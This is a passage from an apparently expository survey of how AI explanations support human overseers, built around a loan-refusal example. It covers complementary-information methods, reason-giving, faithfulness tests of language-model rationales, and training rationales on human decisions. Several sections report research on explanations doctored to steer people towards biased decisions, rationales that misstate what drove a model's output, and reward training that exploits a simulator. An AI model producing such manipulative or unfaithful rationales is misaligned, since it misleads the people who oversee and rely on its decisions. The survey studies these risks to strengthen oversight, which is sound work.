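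The complementary value of missed payments is zero because the officers' decisions already reflect them completely. Missed payments are still the more useful feature on their own, since a bank that used only them to decide would earn 300 euros per application, compared with 150 if it used only the job change. A low complementary value can also mean that a feature has nothing to do with the outcome, so the bank should check both possibilities.

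Guo and colleagues also define the value for a single case, and their method ILIV-SHAP divides it among the features. It uses Shapley's formula to measure how much each feature adds to the prediction's value for someone who already has the overseer's decision, whereas ordinary SHAP measures how much each feature moves the prediction. For an applicant with missed payments, ordinary SHAP would give those payments a large influence, but ILIV-SHAP would give them zero because the officer refuses such applicants with or without the prediction.

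The result is different for an applicant with a recent job change and no missed payments. The officer would approve the loan, although half of such applicants default and the bank loses 1,500 euros on average. A prediction of 0.50 would prevent this loss, and ILIV-SHAP would attribute most of that benefit to the job change.

The measure can also show what people miss in material they have already seen. Guo and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The participants' judgments captured about 15% of the value of all the available information, and the AI's predictions captured about 65%. With the AI's help, participants still captured only 30%. A flickering face had more complementary value for the participants than for the AI, so it would be worth pointing out to them.

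### Pricing houses with and without complementary highlights

Guo and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP with 421 participants who estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant priced 12 houses alone and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants could base their estimates on six features of each house. Four had plain names, such as the year of construction and the number of fireplaces. The researchers renamed the other two (the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish) "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed their scales, which made them hard to interpret.

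One AI model used all six features and the other used only the four plain ones. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs so that the two were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One group of participants saw no explanation, a second saw SHAP values, and a third saw SHAP values with the features that had high ILIV-SHAP values highlighted. The table shows how many percentage points participants' average error fell when they revised their estimates.

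| Explanation | Model with all six features | Model with only the four plain features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |

With the first model, the highlights improved the result by about one point over either alternative, and both differences were statistically significant. SHAP values alone did not help. With the second model, which provided much less complementary information, participants improved least when they saw the highlights.

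The second result may have occurred because the highlights drew participants' attention to features they had already used, leading them to count the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that this error, called correlation neglect, can make people decide worse after seeing an informative AI signal. The house-price experiment did not test whether this happened, but it suggests that a bank should check how much its officers would learn from complementary highlights before adding them to every classifier.

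With all types of explanation taken together, the model with all six features did not help participants significantly more than the other model. Its extra information made a difference mainly when the display highlighted it. Guo and colleagues built the complementarity into the experiment by disguising two features, and they call for tests in real workplaces. Because participants estimated a price instead of accepting or overriding a recommendation, the results do not show whether the highlights would help an overseer catch wrong recommendations.

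### Evidence that the classifier lacks

The former bank's letter and the new employment contract are complementary in the opposite direction, because only the officer can use them. In a long file, the officer may need help finding such evidence. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to search documents for findings that could improve on a given recommendation. The training has four steps:

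1. A language model lists the findings that appear in a collection of past documents and records which documents contain them.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely each outcome is, given the findings and the recommendation.
3. For each past case, the program selects the smallest set of findings that improves the decision most, and trains the language model to produce that set. If no findings help enough, the correct answer is an empty list.
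4. Further training rewards findings according to how much they would improve the decision, and gives no reward for findings that are not in the document.

The researchers tested the method with 232 participants, who judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. The correct answer was the majority verdict of a large group of annotators. Participants always saw a recommendation, the verdict of one demographic group among those annotators. They were right 49.8% of the time with only the recommendation and 60.9% of the time when they also saw ComplLLM's findings.

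Two other kinds of help made no difference. Participants were 48.0% accurate when shown a list of findings that predicted toxicity but that a program had chosen without considering the recommendation. They were 48.2% accurate when shown the direct prediction of a strong model trained on the same conversations. That model's predictions contained at least as much useful information as ComplLLM's findings, but participants apparently could not use a prediction on its own.

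A cardiologist and an internist also examined ComplLLM's findings for several heart patients and thought most of the findings made medical sense. In one case, though, the method missed the patient's history of heart problems, and in another the internist thought the findings merely agreed with the original prediction.

Guo and colleagues note that ComplLLM ignores rare findings because it cannot estimate their value reliably. The former bank's letter is a rare finding, so it would probably be overlooked. The officer would still have to read unusual documents personally.

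### When to follow each principle

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds no information for an ideal reader who already has both. They conclude that such explanations can help only people who do not make full use of the features. They therefore recommend first testing how people decide without explanations, to see what they miss.

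Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments shows how much this can vary. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were not very good at it. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points. Much of the gain may therefore have come from something other than the explanations' content. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and their own decisions already reflected nearly everything useful in the explanations. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

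Selective explanations nevertheless helped people with the similar task of judging film reviews. Lai and colleagues had deliberately trained their classifier on only 200 reviews, so it often relied on meaningless words, and participants knew better than it did which words mattered. Showing the features that people consider relevant works better when, as here, overseers understand the task well and mainly need to notice when the classifier has gone wrong. It also suits overseers with little time, provided that whoever checks the classifier for faults can still see the features that overseers consider irrelevant.

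Showing complementary information is better when overseers decide poorly alone or when the classifier has learned a pattern they have missed. Such a pattern will often look strange to them, so the display should also give evidence for it. For the job change, the bank could show that 5 of 10 otherwise sound applicants with a recent job change defaulted, compared with 1 of 50 without one, and include a few of these applicants' files.

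The overseer also needs to know how far to trust the pattern. According to *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026), someone who knows exactly how an AI's predictions relate to the truth can benefit from any additional signal in them, but someone unsure of the AI's quality finds it much harder to use the predictions in a way that is guaranteed to be better than ignoring them. Ten applicants are too few to establish a default rate of one half, so the bank should check the pattern on many more files before encouraging officers to refuse people because of it.

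## What should a rationale for a recommended decision contain?

A list of influential features leaves the loan officer to work out what each one means for the decision. A rationale can explain some of this, because sentences can express what a bar chart cannot, such as one fact cancelling another. But a rationale can also sound convincing without containing anything the officer could check.

### Causes and reasons

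In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that an answer explains something only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the listener act in a more informed way and is at least approximately true. They compare a bank telling a refused applicant that "the algorithm's output was no" to telling a child "because I said so". The bank's answer is true and names a cause of the refusal, but it gives no insight into how the decision came about.

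Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, add a distinction from the philosophy of action between normative and motivating reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is a consideration on which someone acted, whether or not it is true. A person who eats spinach because they wrongly believe it is a good source of iron has a motivating reason that is not a normative one. A classifier has no beliefs, so Baum and colleagues use "motivating reason" loosely, for information that helped to determine its output.

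In the loan case, the two missed payments are a motivating reason for refusal but hardly a normative one, since the former bank caused them. The permanent contract is a normative reason for approval, but the classifier was never given this information. Baum and colleagues recommend that rationales give motivating reasons, because systems make mistakes. If software searched the file for good reasons to refuse and printed those instead, the officer could not tell that the score rests on a bad reason.

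### The argument from responsibility

Baum and colleagues also argue that an overseer who lacks an explanation often cannot be morally responsible for the decision. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager who uses a hiring system, and April, a Black applicant. The argument runs as follows:

1. When a high-stakes decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who can fittingly take the blame. This encourages decision-makers to be careful, and it does justice to the person they wronged.
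2. The system's developers and buyers often cannot be that person, because they could not foresee the particular output or because they chose the best system available. A human should therefore make the final decision.
3. People are directly responsible for a decision only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. If the system marked her down for her race and he cannot find this out, he is not in a position to know that he is discriminating against her.
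4. Suppose Herbert thinks April is among the top three applicants, for good but inconclusive reasons such as her grades at Yale and her work experience abroad, and the system leaves her out. It may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation, Herbert cannot tell which.
5. Whatever he decides is then arbitrary. He does not know whether he is wronging April or harming his company, so he is not directly responsible for doing either.
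6. In such disagreements, he can therefore be directly responsible only if he has a suitable explanation of the recommendation.

Baum and colleagues favour explanations that give the system's reasons, because Herbert can compare them with his own. He and the system may disagree about a fact, such as how much work experience April has, or about how a fact should affect the decision. Suppose both know that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system takes the bribe to cancel the value of her Yale degree and to show poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but counts her family's connections in her favour. A counterfactual explanation ("without the bribe, the system would have recommended her") would not show him whether the system counted the bribe against her degree, her character or both.

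Herbert could also follow whichever of the two has been right more often. Baum and colleagues accept that this sometimes works, but the two track records may be equally good, or impossible to establish, as with refused loan applications. Herbert could not tell even from a good record whether this rejection is discriminatory, so the objection does not refute step 3. Step 5 is more doubtful, because someone who knows he cannot tell whether a decision is fair, but makes it instead of escalating it, may well deserve blame.

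### Do machine-given reasons work like human ones?

Baum and colleagues want systems to provide reasons as human experts do. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that, unlike AI systems, people who give a reason tend to bring their later conduct into line with it, partly because others criticise them if they don't.

Peters cites experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, then asked people to justify their choice. Most did not notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. When they later chose between the same two faces again, they kept picking the one they had defended, so the reasons predicted their later choices even though they were false when first given.

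Explanation software does not change the classifier it explains. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while the explanation cites age, which correlates with ethnicity in the records. The explanation remains false until a programmer notices. People may trust it anyway, because they are used to people who give reasons and then try to act consistently with them.

Baum and colleagues could reply that Herbert needs to settle only one disagreement, so it is enough for the reasons to be faithful to this output. A fixed classifier is also consistent without any commitment, since it gives the same score whenever it receives the same inputs. The problem in Peters's example comes from an unfaithful explanation. Self-regulation makes people consistent without making them right, as with the participants who came to prefer a face they had rejected.

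People can also check that a classifier's decisions match its rationales. If a bank's rationales cite missed payments, its analysts can test across many files whether missed payments affect the classifier's decisions as stated, and correct the classifier or the rationales if they don't. Peters compares only one human with one machine, and leaves room for such combinations of people and interpretable algorithms. Rationales can still lead to misplaced trust. A sentence such as "we do not lend to people who have recently missed payments" sounds like a policy, so a rationale should use it only if the bank has that policy.

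### Reasons on both sides

A rationale can give only the evidence for a recommendation, or it can include the evidence against it too. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) illustrates this choice with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what the right decision is and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you the evidence for and against it. Three people chose Bluster when Miller asked an audience of more than 100 which friend they would prefer.

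There is a case for Prudence regardless of how popular it is. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one explanation of a problem did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. A one-sided rationale gives an overseer no evidence against the recommendation with which to test it in this way.

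Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate evidence on both sides with a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature value x, it is

log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. In the loan case, h is "this applicant will default". Suppose 24% of all applicants default and the classifier uses three features that are independent of one another among defaulters and among repayers:

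| Feature value | Frequency among defaulters relative to repayers | Weight of evidence for default |
|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments | 4 times | +1.39 |
| 35% of income goes to debts | 1.2 times | +0.18 |
| Long-standing customer | 0.3 times | −1.20 |

The weights add up to 0.37. Adding this to −1.15, the log odds of a 24% risk, gives −0.79, or a risk of 31%. A rationale with only the two reasons for refusal would suggest a risk of 60%. The measure also avoids one problem with influence scores. A suppressor such as the payday effect is equally common among defaulters and repayers, so its weight is zero. But if two features overlap, adding their weights counts the evidence they share twice.

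A rationale can also contrast the recommendation with the next-best decision. This adds little when the only choices are approval and refusal, because a reason for one is a reason against the other. If the bank could also offer half the amount, the officer would need to know why the classifier recommends refusing rather than lending less. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) instead contrasts the AI's choice with the one the person would probably have made. Miller objects that such contrasts still defend the recommendation, because they explain why the alternative is worse and leave out the reasons for choosing it.

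### Evidence that the overseer can check

Reasons on both sides help only if the overseer can check whether they are true. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong. For each claim, participants could open the two documents behind the verdict before choosing whether to use it or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, and a third saw only the verdict with a percentage for certainty.

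| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% of participants |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the verdicts, whether right or wrong. Participants named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source. Those who received a written explanation read fewer of the documents, so an explanation can partly replace the checking it should encourage. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped.

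Where the designer puts the evidence also affects whether people read it. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. In their own study, the documents were on the same screen, and 64% of participants opened all of them. A loan officer is more likely to read the former bank's letter if it opens beside the rationale.

Participants used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty, although the researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to correctness. A stated percentage therefore influences people even when it is uninformative, so a bank should check its figures against actual outcomes before displaying them, and explain what they measure. A score of 0.31, for example, does not mean that the classifier is 31% or 69% sure that refusal is right. To convey that kind of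 doubt, the bank could report how many equally accurate models disagree. Some participants found the written explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing, so a count may work better than a paragraph.

### Leaving out the recommendation

A wrong recommendation can mislead people whether it comes as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, found that people who saw a wrong AI suggestion in any of these forms made more wrong decisions than people who saw no suggestion. Given a wrong label with no explanation, tutors made the wrong decision in 66% of cases and online participants in 76%.

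Miller therefore proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system may narrow down the options, and the person chooses which to examine and sees the evidence for and against each. The system need not recommend any of them. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. Miller recommends this approach for infrequent decisions with fairly high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations and explanations might also ignore evidence, and that the approach probably takes more mental effort.

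Le and colleagues tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price by dividing 100 points among the three options. The model's prediction was wrong for six of the houses. The Brier score measures how far participants' points were from the truth, so lower scores are better.

| What participants saw | Matched wrong predictions | Departed from right predictions | Brier score |
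|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence without the prediction | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices, without the prediction | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

Participants made significantly better judgments when they saw evidence about all three prices than with either alternative, and they took no more time. Simply hiding the prediction did not help, apparently because participants could not tell which price the evidence supported. The method still depends on good evidence. For one house, all the evidence pointed to a medium price and every participant who explained their answer chose medium, but the actual price was high.

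Whether leaving out the prediction improves accuracy also depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with the group that saw the prediction, the group with evidence for all prices avoided 20.6 more of every 100 wrong predictions, but also rejected 6.6 more of every 100 right ones. If people behaved the same way with other models, and always found the right answer after rejecting a wrong prediction, leaving out the prediction would improve accuracy only for models that are right less than about 76% of the time. The bank's classifier is right in 80 cases out of 100, so leaving out its prediction would gain about 4 correct decisions per 100 cases and lose about 5. A bank that wants its officers to act as a safeguard might still accept the net loss.

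*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the framework. In the experiment, 375 people in Germany used 20 characteristics, such as age and education, to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The evidence consisted of SHAP values, which were also turned into text.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
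|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant, but all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two without it. Only 63% of the participants who had to request the evidence opened both sides every time. This may be one reason why the results differ from those of Le and colleagues, whose participants saw some evidence by default. This study also used SHAP values as evidence, whereas Le and colleagues used weights of evidence.

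Neither experiment involved experts, for whom Miller mainly intended the approach. Experts can also benefit from a recommendation with reasons. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless lesions) of 82.7% when an AI explained its diagnoses, compared with 79.9% when the same kind of support came without explanations. The loan officer handles many files and uses a classifier that is usually right, so it seems reasonable to keep the recommendation but show evidence against it on the same screen.

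### Two rationales for the loan

A rationale along these lines might read:

> The recommendation is to refuse the application because the estimated risk of default is 31% and the bank's limit is 20%. Two facts support refusal: the applicant missed two payments last spring (credit record, page 3), and debts take 35% of the applicant's income (bank statements, page 5). Without the missed payments, the estimate would be 17% and the recommendation would be approval. The applicant has had a savings account with this bank for nine years (page 1), which counts against refusal. The file also contains a letter from the applicant's former bank (page 8) and an employment contract (page 9), which were not used for the estimate. Of 100 equally accurate models, 30 would approve the application.

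A language model could also produce this:

> The applicant has a concerning pattern of repayment difficulties, limited job stability and substantial existing commitments. After weighing all relevant circumstances, we consider refusal the prudent and responsible decision.

The second version reads more smoothly, but the officer can do little with it except agree or disagree. The word "pattern" suggests that the applicant habitually misses payments, when in fact another bank failed to transfer two of them. "Limited job stability" conflicts with the new contract, and "all relevant circumstances" is false because the classifier received neither the contract nor the letter. The first version contains the same misleading fact about the missed payments, but it shows that the recommendation depends on them and directs the officer to page 8.

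### Does a model-written rationale follow the model?

Simple software can fill in the first rationale from the classifier's numbers. If a language model writes the text or makes the recommendation itself, the bank has to test whether the text is faithful, because a rationale can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent and understandable people find an explanation) and from utility (whether it helps them reach their goal).

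A common test is to change the input and check whether the rationale reflects the change. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) uses a task in which a language model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The experimenter inserts a word and runs the model again in a fresh session. In one example, adding "exultantly" changed the answer from "neither" to "contradicts", and the new explanation mentioned the word. In another, adding "grayish" changed the answer from 99.8% "neither" to 93.8% "follows", but the new explanation didn't mention the word.

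The simplest measure is how often the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the model's answer. A model could score perfectly by repeating its entire input in every explanation. A stricter measure correlates how much each inserted word changes the model's predictions with how much importance the explanation gives that word, so repeating the whole input earns no credit.

The bank could run the same test on its loan rationales. If it deletes the missed payments, the score falls to 0.17, and a faithful rationale should no longer mention repayment problems. If it changes something the classifier never receives, such as the applicant's name, the reasons should stay the same.

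*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of a loan rationale that fails this kind of test. A language model assessed a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 who wanted to borrow $3,064. When the application was in flawless English, the model approved it and cited the applicant's low debts and stable profession. When the researchers added grammatical errors but left the finances unchanged, the model refused the loan and cited the credit score. A loan officer who read only the refusal would find nothing odd. Language models' answers can vary from run to run, so a bank would need to repeat the comparison with many applications to establish a bias.

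A rationale can also be too vague to test. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models that decided on real mortgage applications, found that models gave "Other" as the reason for refusal more often for applicants from minority neighbourhoods. Instructions to avoid bias widened this gap.

Counterfactuals that a language model writes about itself are easier to test. If a model writes that it would have approved the loan with debts at 30% of income, the bank can enter 30% in a new session and check whether it does. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found such statements unreliable. A good counterfactual must also do more than change the decision, since a model could name a change so drastic that any lender would approve. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also measures how small the change is and how well it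 matches the evidence people consider relevant.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Observers predicted a model's answers to related questions better when they had read the model's explanation of its first answer. This is compatible with the failures above, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the grammatical errors that decided one application.

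Researchers also disagree about what these tests measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the processes that produce their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to come from real introspection. But it considers the existing tests unsuitable, because even removing a comma can change a model's answer. An inserted word may therefore change the answer without being a reason for it in any useful sense. Testers can partly allow for this by also making meaningless edits and counting how often those change the decision.

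For the loan classifier, the bank can avoid much of this uncertainty by using the language model only to phrase reasons that other software has calculated. A program can then check every number and page reference against the file before the officer sees the text.

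## Can rationales be chosen by their effect on human decisions?

A language model can write dozens of rationales for refusing the same loan, all consistent with the applicant's file. One might lead with the missed payments and another with the share of income that goes to debts. The bank could choose among them by a rule, such as always giving evidence on both sides. It could also test them on loan officers and keep the ones that lead the officers to the best decisions.

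### Four possible targets

A program that chooses or trains rationales automatically needs a score for each candidate. Researchers have used four kinds of score:

- Preference: people see two rationales and pick the one they like better.
- The model's own accuracy: the language model writes a rationale and then decides the case itself, and the score depends on whether that decision is right.
- Agreement: how likely the overseer is to follow the recommendation after reading the rationale.
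- Correct decisions: how likely the overseer is to decide correctly after reading it.

If there are only two possible decisions, the overseer's decision is correct exactly when they follow a right recommendation or reject a wrong one. With accuracy *p*, agreement rate *a* and error recovery rate *r*, the share of correct decisions is again p·a + (1 − p)·r, while the share of recommendations followed is p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − r).

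Suppose a balanced style of rationale leads to a = 0.90 and r = 0.60, and a forceful style leads to a = 0.98 and r = 0.20.

| Accuracy of recommendations | Followed, balanced | Followed, forceful | Correct, balanced | Correct, forceful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.0% | 90.8% | 78.0% | 66.8% |
| 80% | 80.0% | 94.4% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| 95% | 87.5% | 97.1% | 88.5% | 94.1% |

A program that rewards agreement always chooses the forceful style. A program that rewards correct decisions chooses the balanced style when fewer than about 83% of the recommendations are right. Above that level it also chooses the forceful style, even though officers then catch only a fifth of the errors. It can avoid this only if it can identify the recommendations that are likely to be wrong and explain them differently.

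### Choosing explanations with a model of the user

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) had a program learn which explanations to show each player of Quizbowl, a trivia game in which clues appear word by word and players compete to answer early. An AI suggested an answer, and the program could add any of 20 combinations of the AI's other guesses, similar past questions, highlighted words, and advice on whether to answer now. After each question, the program updated its estimate of what worked for that player, while still trying combinations it was unsure about. It gave more credit for earlier correct answers, scoring them 0.3 points halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end.

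In a tournament, expert players with tailored explanations scored higher than those who saw every explanation, and higher than the AI playing alone. Crowdworkers with tailored explanations did about as well as the AI alone, and only slightly better than crowdworkers who saw every explanation. Each experiment had just 20 players, spread over several conditions.

*User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2024) describes a system that chooses explanations to increase users' agreement with an AI. Participants traded a stock in a simulation with the help of an AI's price forecasts. A model trained on data from earlier traders predicted how a participant would trade after seeing each of 512 combinations of heat maps and written reasons. The system then showed the combination predicted to bring the trade closest to the one the AI favoured.

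In a period when 75% of the forecasts were right, this generally earned participants more than showing every explanation. In a period when only 33% were right, no better than chance, participants did worse than those who saw every explanation. Their trades did not move closer to the AI's in that period, so they may have noticed that it was unreliable, but they still traded poorly.

Li and Yin (2024) went further and altered the explanations themselves in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the displayed feature influences. For each new case, they started with random influences and adjusted them until the network predicted the decision they wanted. The influences had to add up in favour of the recommendation, but the method never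 queried the classifier they were supposed to explain.

They first used this to do harm, steering participants in one task towards predicting high incomes for men and low incomes for women. Participants' errors became more unequal between the sexes than when they saw genuine LIME or SHAP values. The same happened between Black and white defendants when participants predicted reoffending. Li and Yin then steered people towards a best estimate of the right answer, which they calculated by combining the AI's prediction with a prediction of what the person would have decided alone. This raised accuracy in three of four tasks. In both cases, participants rated the altered influences as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than genuine ones.

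Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, applied the same idea to written reasons. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each feature might have contributed to a prediction, without access to the classifier's workings. Showing people all the analyses, or a random sequence of them, did not significantly change their accuracy. When a program chose the analyses using a model of human behaviour, people decided more accurately than with a random order or an order based on LIME, and they relied less on wrong predictions.

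The program did this largely by presenting one side. Of the analyses it showed first in the income task, 66% supported the AI's prediction when the target was for the person to agree, and 5% did when the target was for them to disagree. Li and colleagues call the method a double-edged sword because someone with other aims could easily set a different target.

### Training a model on human decisions

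Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the language model that writes the explanations. In their reinforcement learning method, HD-RL, the model writes many explanations, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An explanation's score depends on what real readers would probably do with it, whereas ComplLLM rewards findings that an ideal reader could use.

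In the main task, people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. The work had five steps:

1. The researchers collected 2,260 Reddit posts from before the release of ChatGPT. A language model summarised each post and wrote a new one of similar length from the summary.
2. Three language models wrote hints for some of the posts. Each hint began with "Look for" and named a feature of the text, and none gave a verdict.
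3. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions with these hints and learned the right answer after each one. They were right 51.3% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.
4. The researchers trained a simulator on these decisions. Given a post and its hints, it estimates the probability that a person will answer "AI".
5. The model in training, Qwen 3.6, wrote eight sets of hints for each of a new group of posts. The simulator scored them, and training made the better sets more likely.

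If *q* is the simulator's estimate of the probability that a person will decide correctly, the reward is log *q*, minus small penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. For an AI-written post, hints that would lead 70% of readers to answer "AI" score log 0.70 = −0.36, while hints that would lead 35% to do so score −1.05. Because of the logarithm, the reward drops most steeply when hints are badly misleading. A fall in *q* from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.69, but a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by 0.12.

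The simulator was useful but imprecise. Given two sets of hints for the same unseen post, it picked the one that had led to more correct decisions 64.1% of the time, counting ties as half. This rose to 72.4% when the two sets differed by at least 25 percentage points. Only about four people on average had judged each set, so the measured differences were uncertain.

In the final experiment, 1,277 people made 14,789 judgments about 678 other posts. The table shows their accuracy, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

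| Hints | All posts | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 63.8% | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| HD-RL with a simulator trained on synthetic decisions | 55.2% | 61.9% | 48.3% |
| Trained for the model's own accuracy | 54.7% | 61.1% | 48.2% |
| Trained for readers' preference | 54.0% | 62.9% | 44.9% |
| Untrained model, given examples of good and bad hints | 53.1% | 63.3% | 42.6% |
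| Untrained model | 51.2% | 59.9% | 42.4% |
| None | 50.2% | 55.0% | 45.4% |

HD-RL's lead over every other condition was statistically significant. However, the website did not offer all seven conditions at the same time, which slightly weakens the comparison.

Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with short speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. Accuracy was 61.7% with HD-RL, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model that had seen examples, and 50.7% without hints.

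### Why the other targets worked less well

Training for preference produced hints that new participants preferred to the original hints in 62.2% of comparisons. But people's preferences barely predicted which hints would help. When an AI-written post had one set of hints that suggested an AI author and another that suggested a human, participants preferred the first set only 50.8% of the time. They tended to prefer much longer hints.

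The model trained for its own accuracy identified the author of 85.6% of the posts, but people who read its hints were right only 54.7% of the time. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) had already found that a model's task performance poorly predicts whether its rationales help people.

Language models also made poor substitutes for human readers. When Qwen was prompted to act as a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time, while people given the same hints were right 51.3% of the time. Shu and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already recognise AI writing, so a simulator trained on its answers did not learn what people need to be told.

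The ordinary hints also tended to point to signs of human authorship, whoever had written the post. One AI-written post about a new job included the words "pumped but pretty nervous too". A hint could describe this as informal, emotional language, which suggests a human, or as a neatly balanced contrast, which suggests an AI. Another language model, which did not see the posts, classified 81.4% of HD-RL's hints for AI-written posts as suggesting an AI author, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

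This may explain most of HD-RL's advantage on AI-written posts. In the original data, people were right about such posts 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested an AI and 37.3% of the time when they suggested a human. If those rates also held for HD-RL's hints, accuracy would be 0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%, close to the 60.8% in the table. The calculation is rough because the figures come from different samples, but it suggests that HD-RL helped mainly by pointing to the right answer more often, rather than by making people better at weighing the evidence.

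### Hidden verdicts and unfaithful reasons

Shu and colleagues left out the verdict so that people would not anchor on it, but a hint can give away the answer without stating it. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) describes such leaks. If a rationale says that Mexico is one of the largest coffee producers, a reader can pick "Mexico" from a list of answers without seeing the question. Similarly, the hint "Look for neatly balanced contrasts" suggests that a text is AI-written to anyone who associates tidy prose with AI.

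None of the seven groups saw a plain verdict, so the experiment can't show whether the hints were better than a verdict. A person who copied the answers of the model trained for its own accuracy would have scored more than 20 points higher than the HD-RL group. Hints do have one advantage over a verdict, because readers can check whether the post contains the feature.

The reward doesn't require the hints to be faithful, because it depends on the post, the hints and the right answer, but not on how any model judged the post. Training favours "neatly balanced" over "informal" for an AI-written post because of its effect on readers, even if the balance of the phrase played no part in the model's own assessment. This does little harm when people only want to know who wrote a post, but a loan officer also needs to know what the classifier did. If officers respond strongly to missed payments,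 a model trained this way could learn to emphasise them in every justified refusal, even when the score depended on something else. Officers would then not see faulty uses of other features.

Training can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. The simulator predicted that people would be right 71.2% of the time with HD-RL's hints, but the unadjusted result was 63.7%. For the other three trained models, its predictions were either correct or too low. One would expect this if training favors hints that the simulator rates highly, including some it overrates. A bank should therefore test the finished rationales on people who played no part in the training.

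### Does persuasive wording help?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a class. All of them saw a prediction by the language model GPT-4o and learned the right answer after each case. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language.

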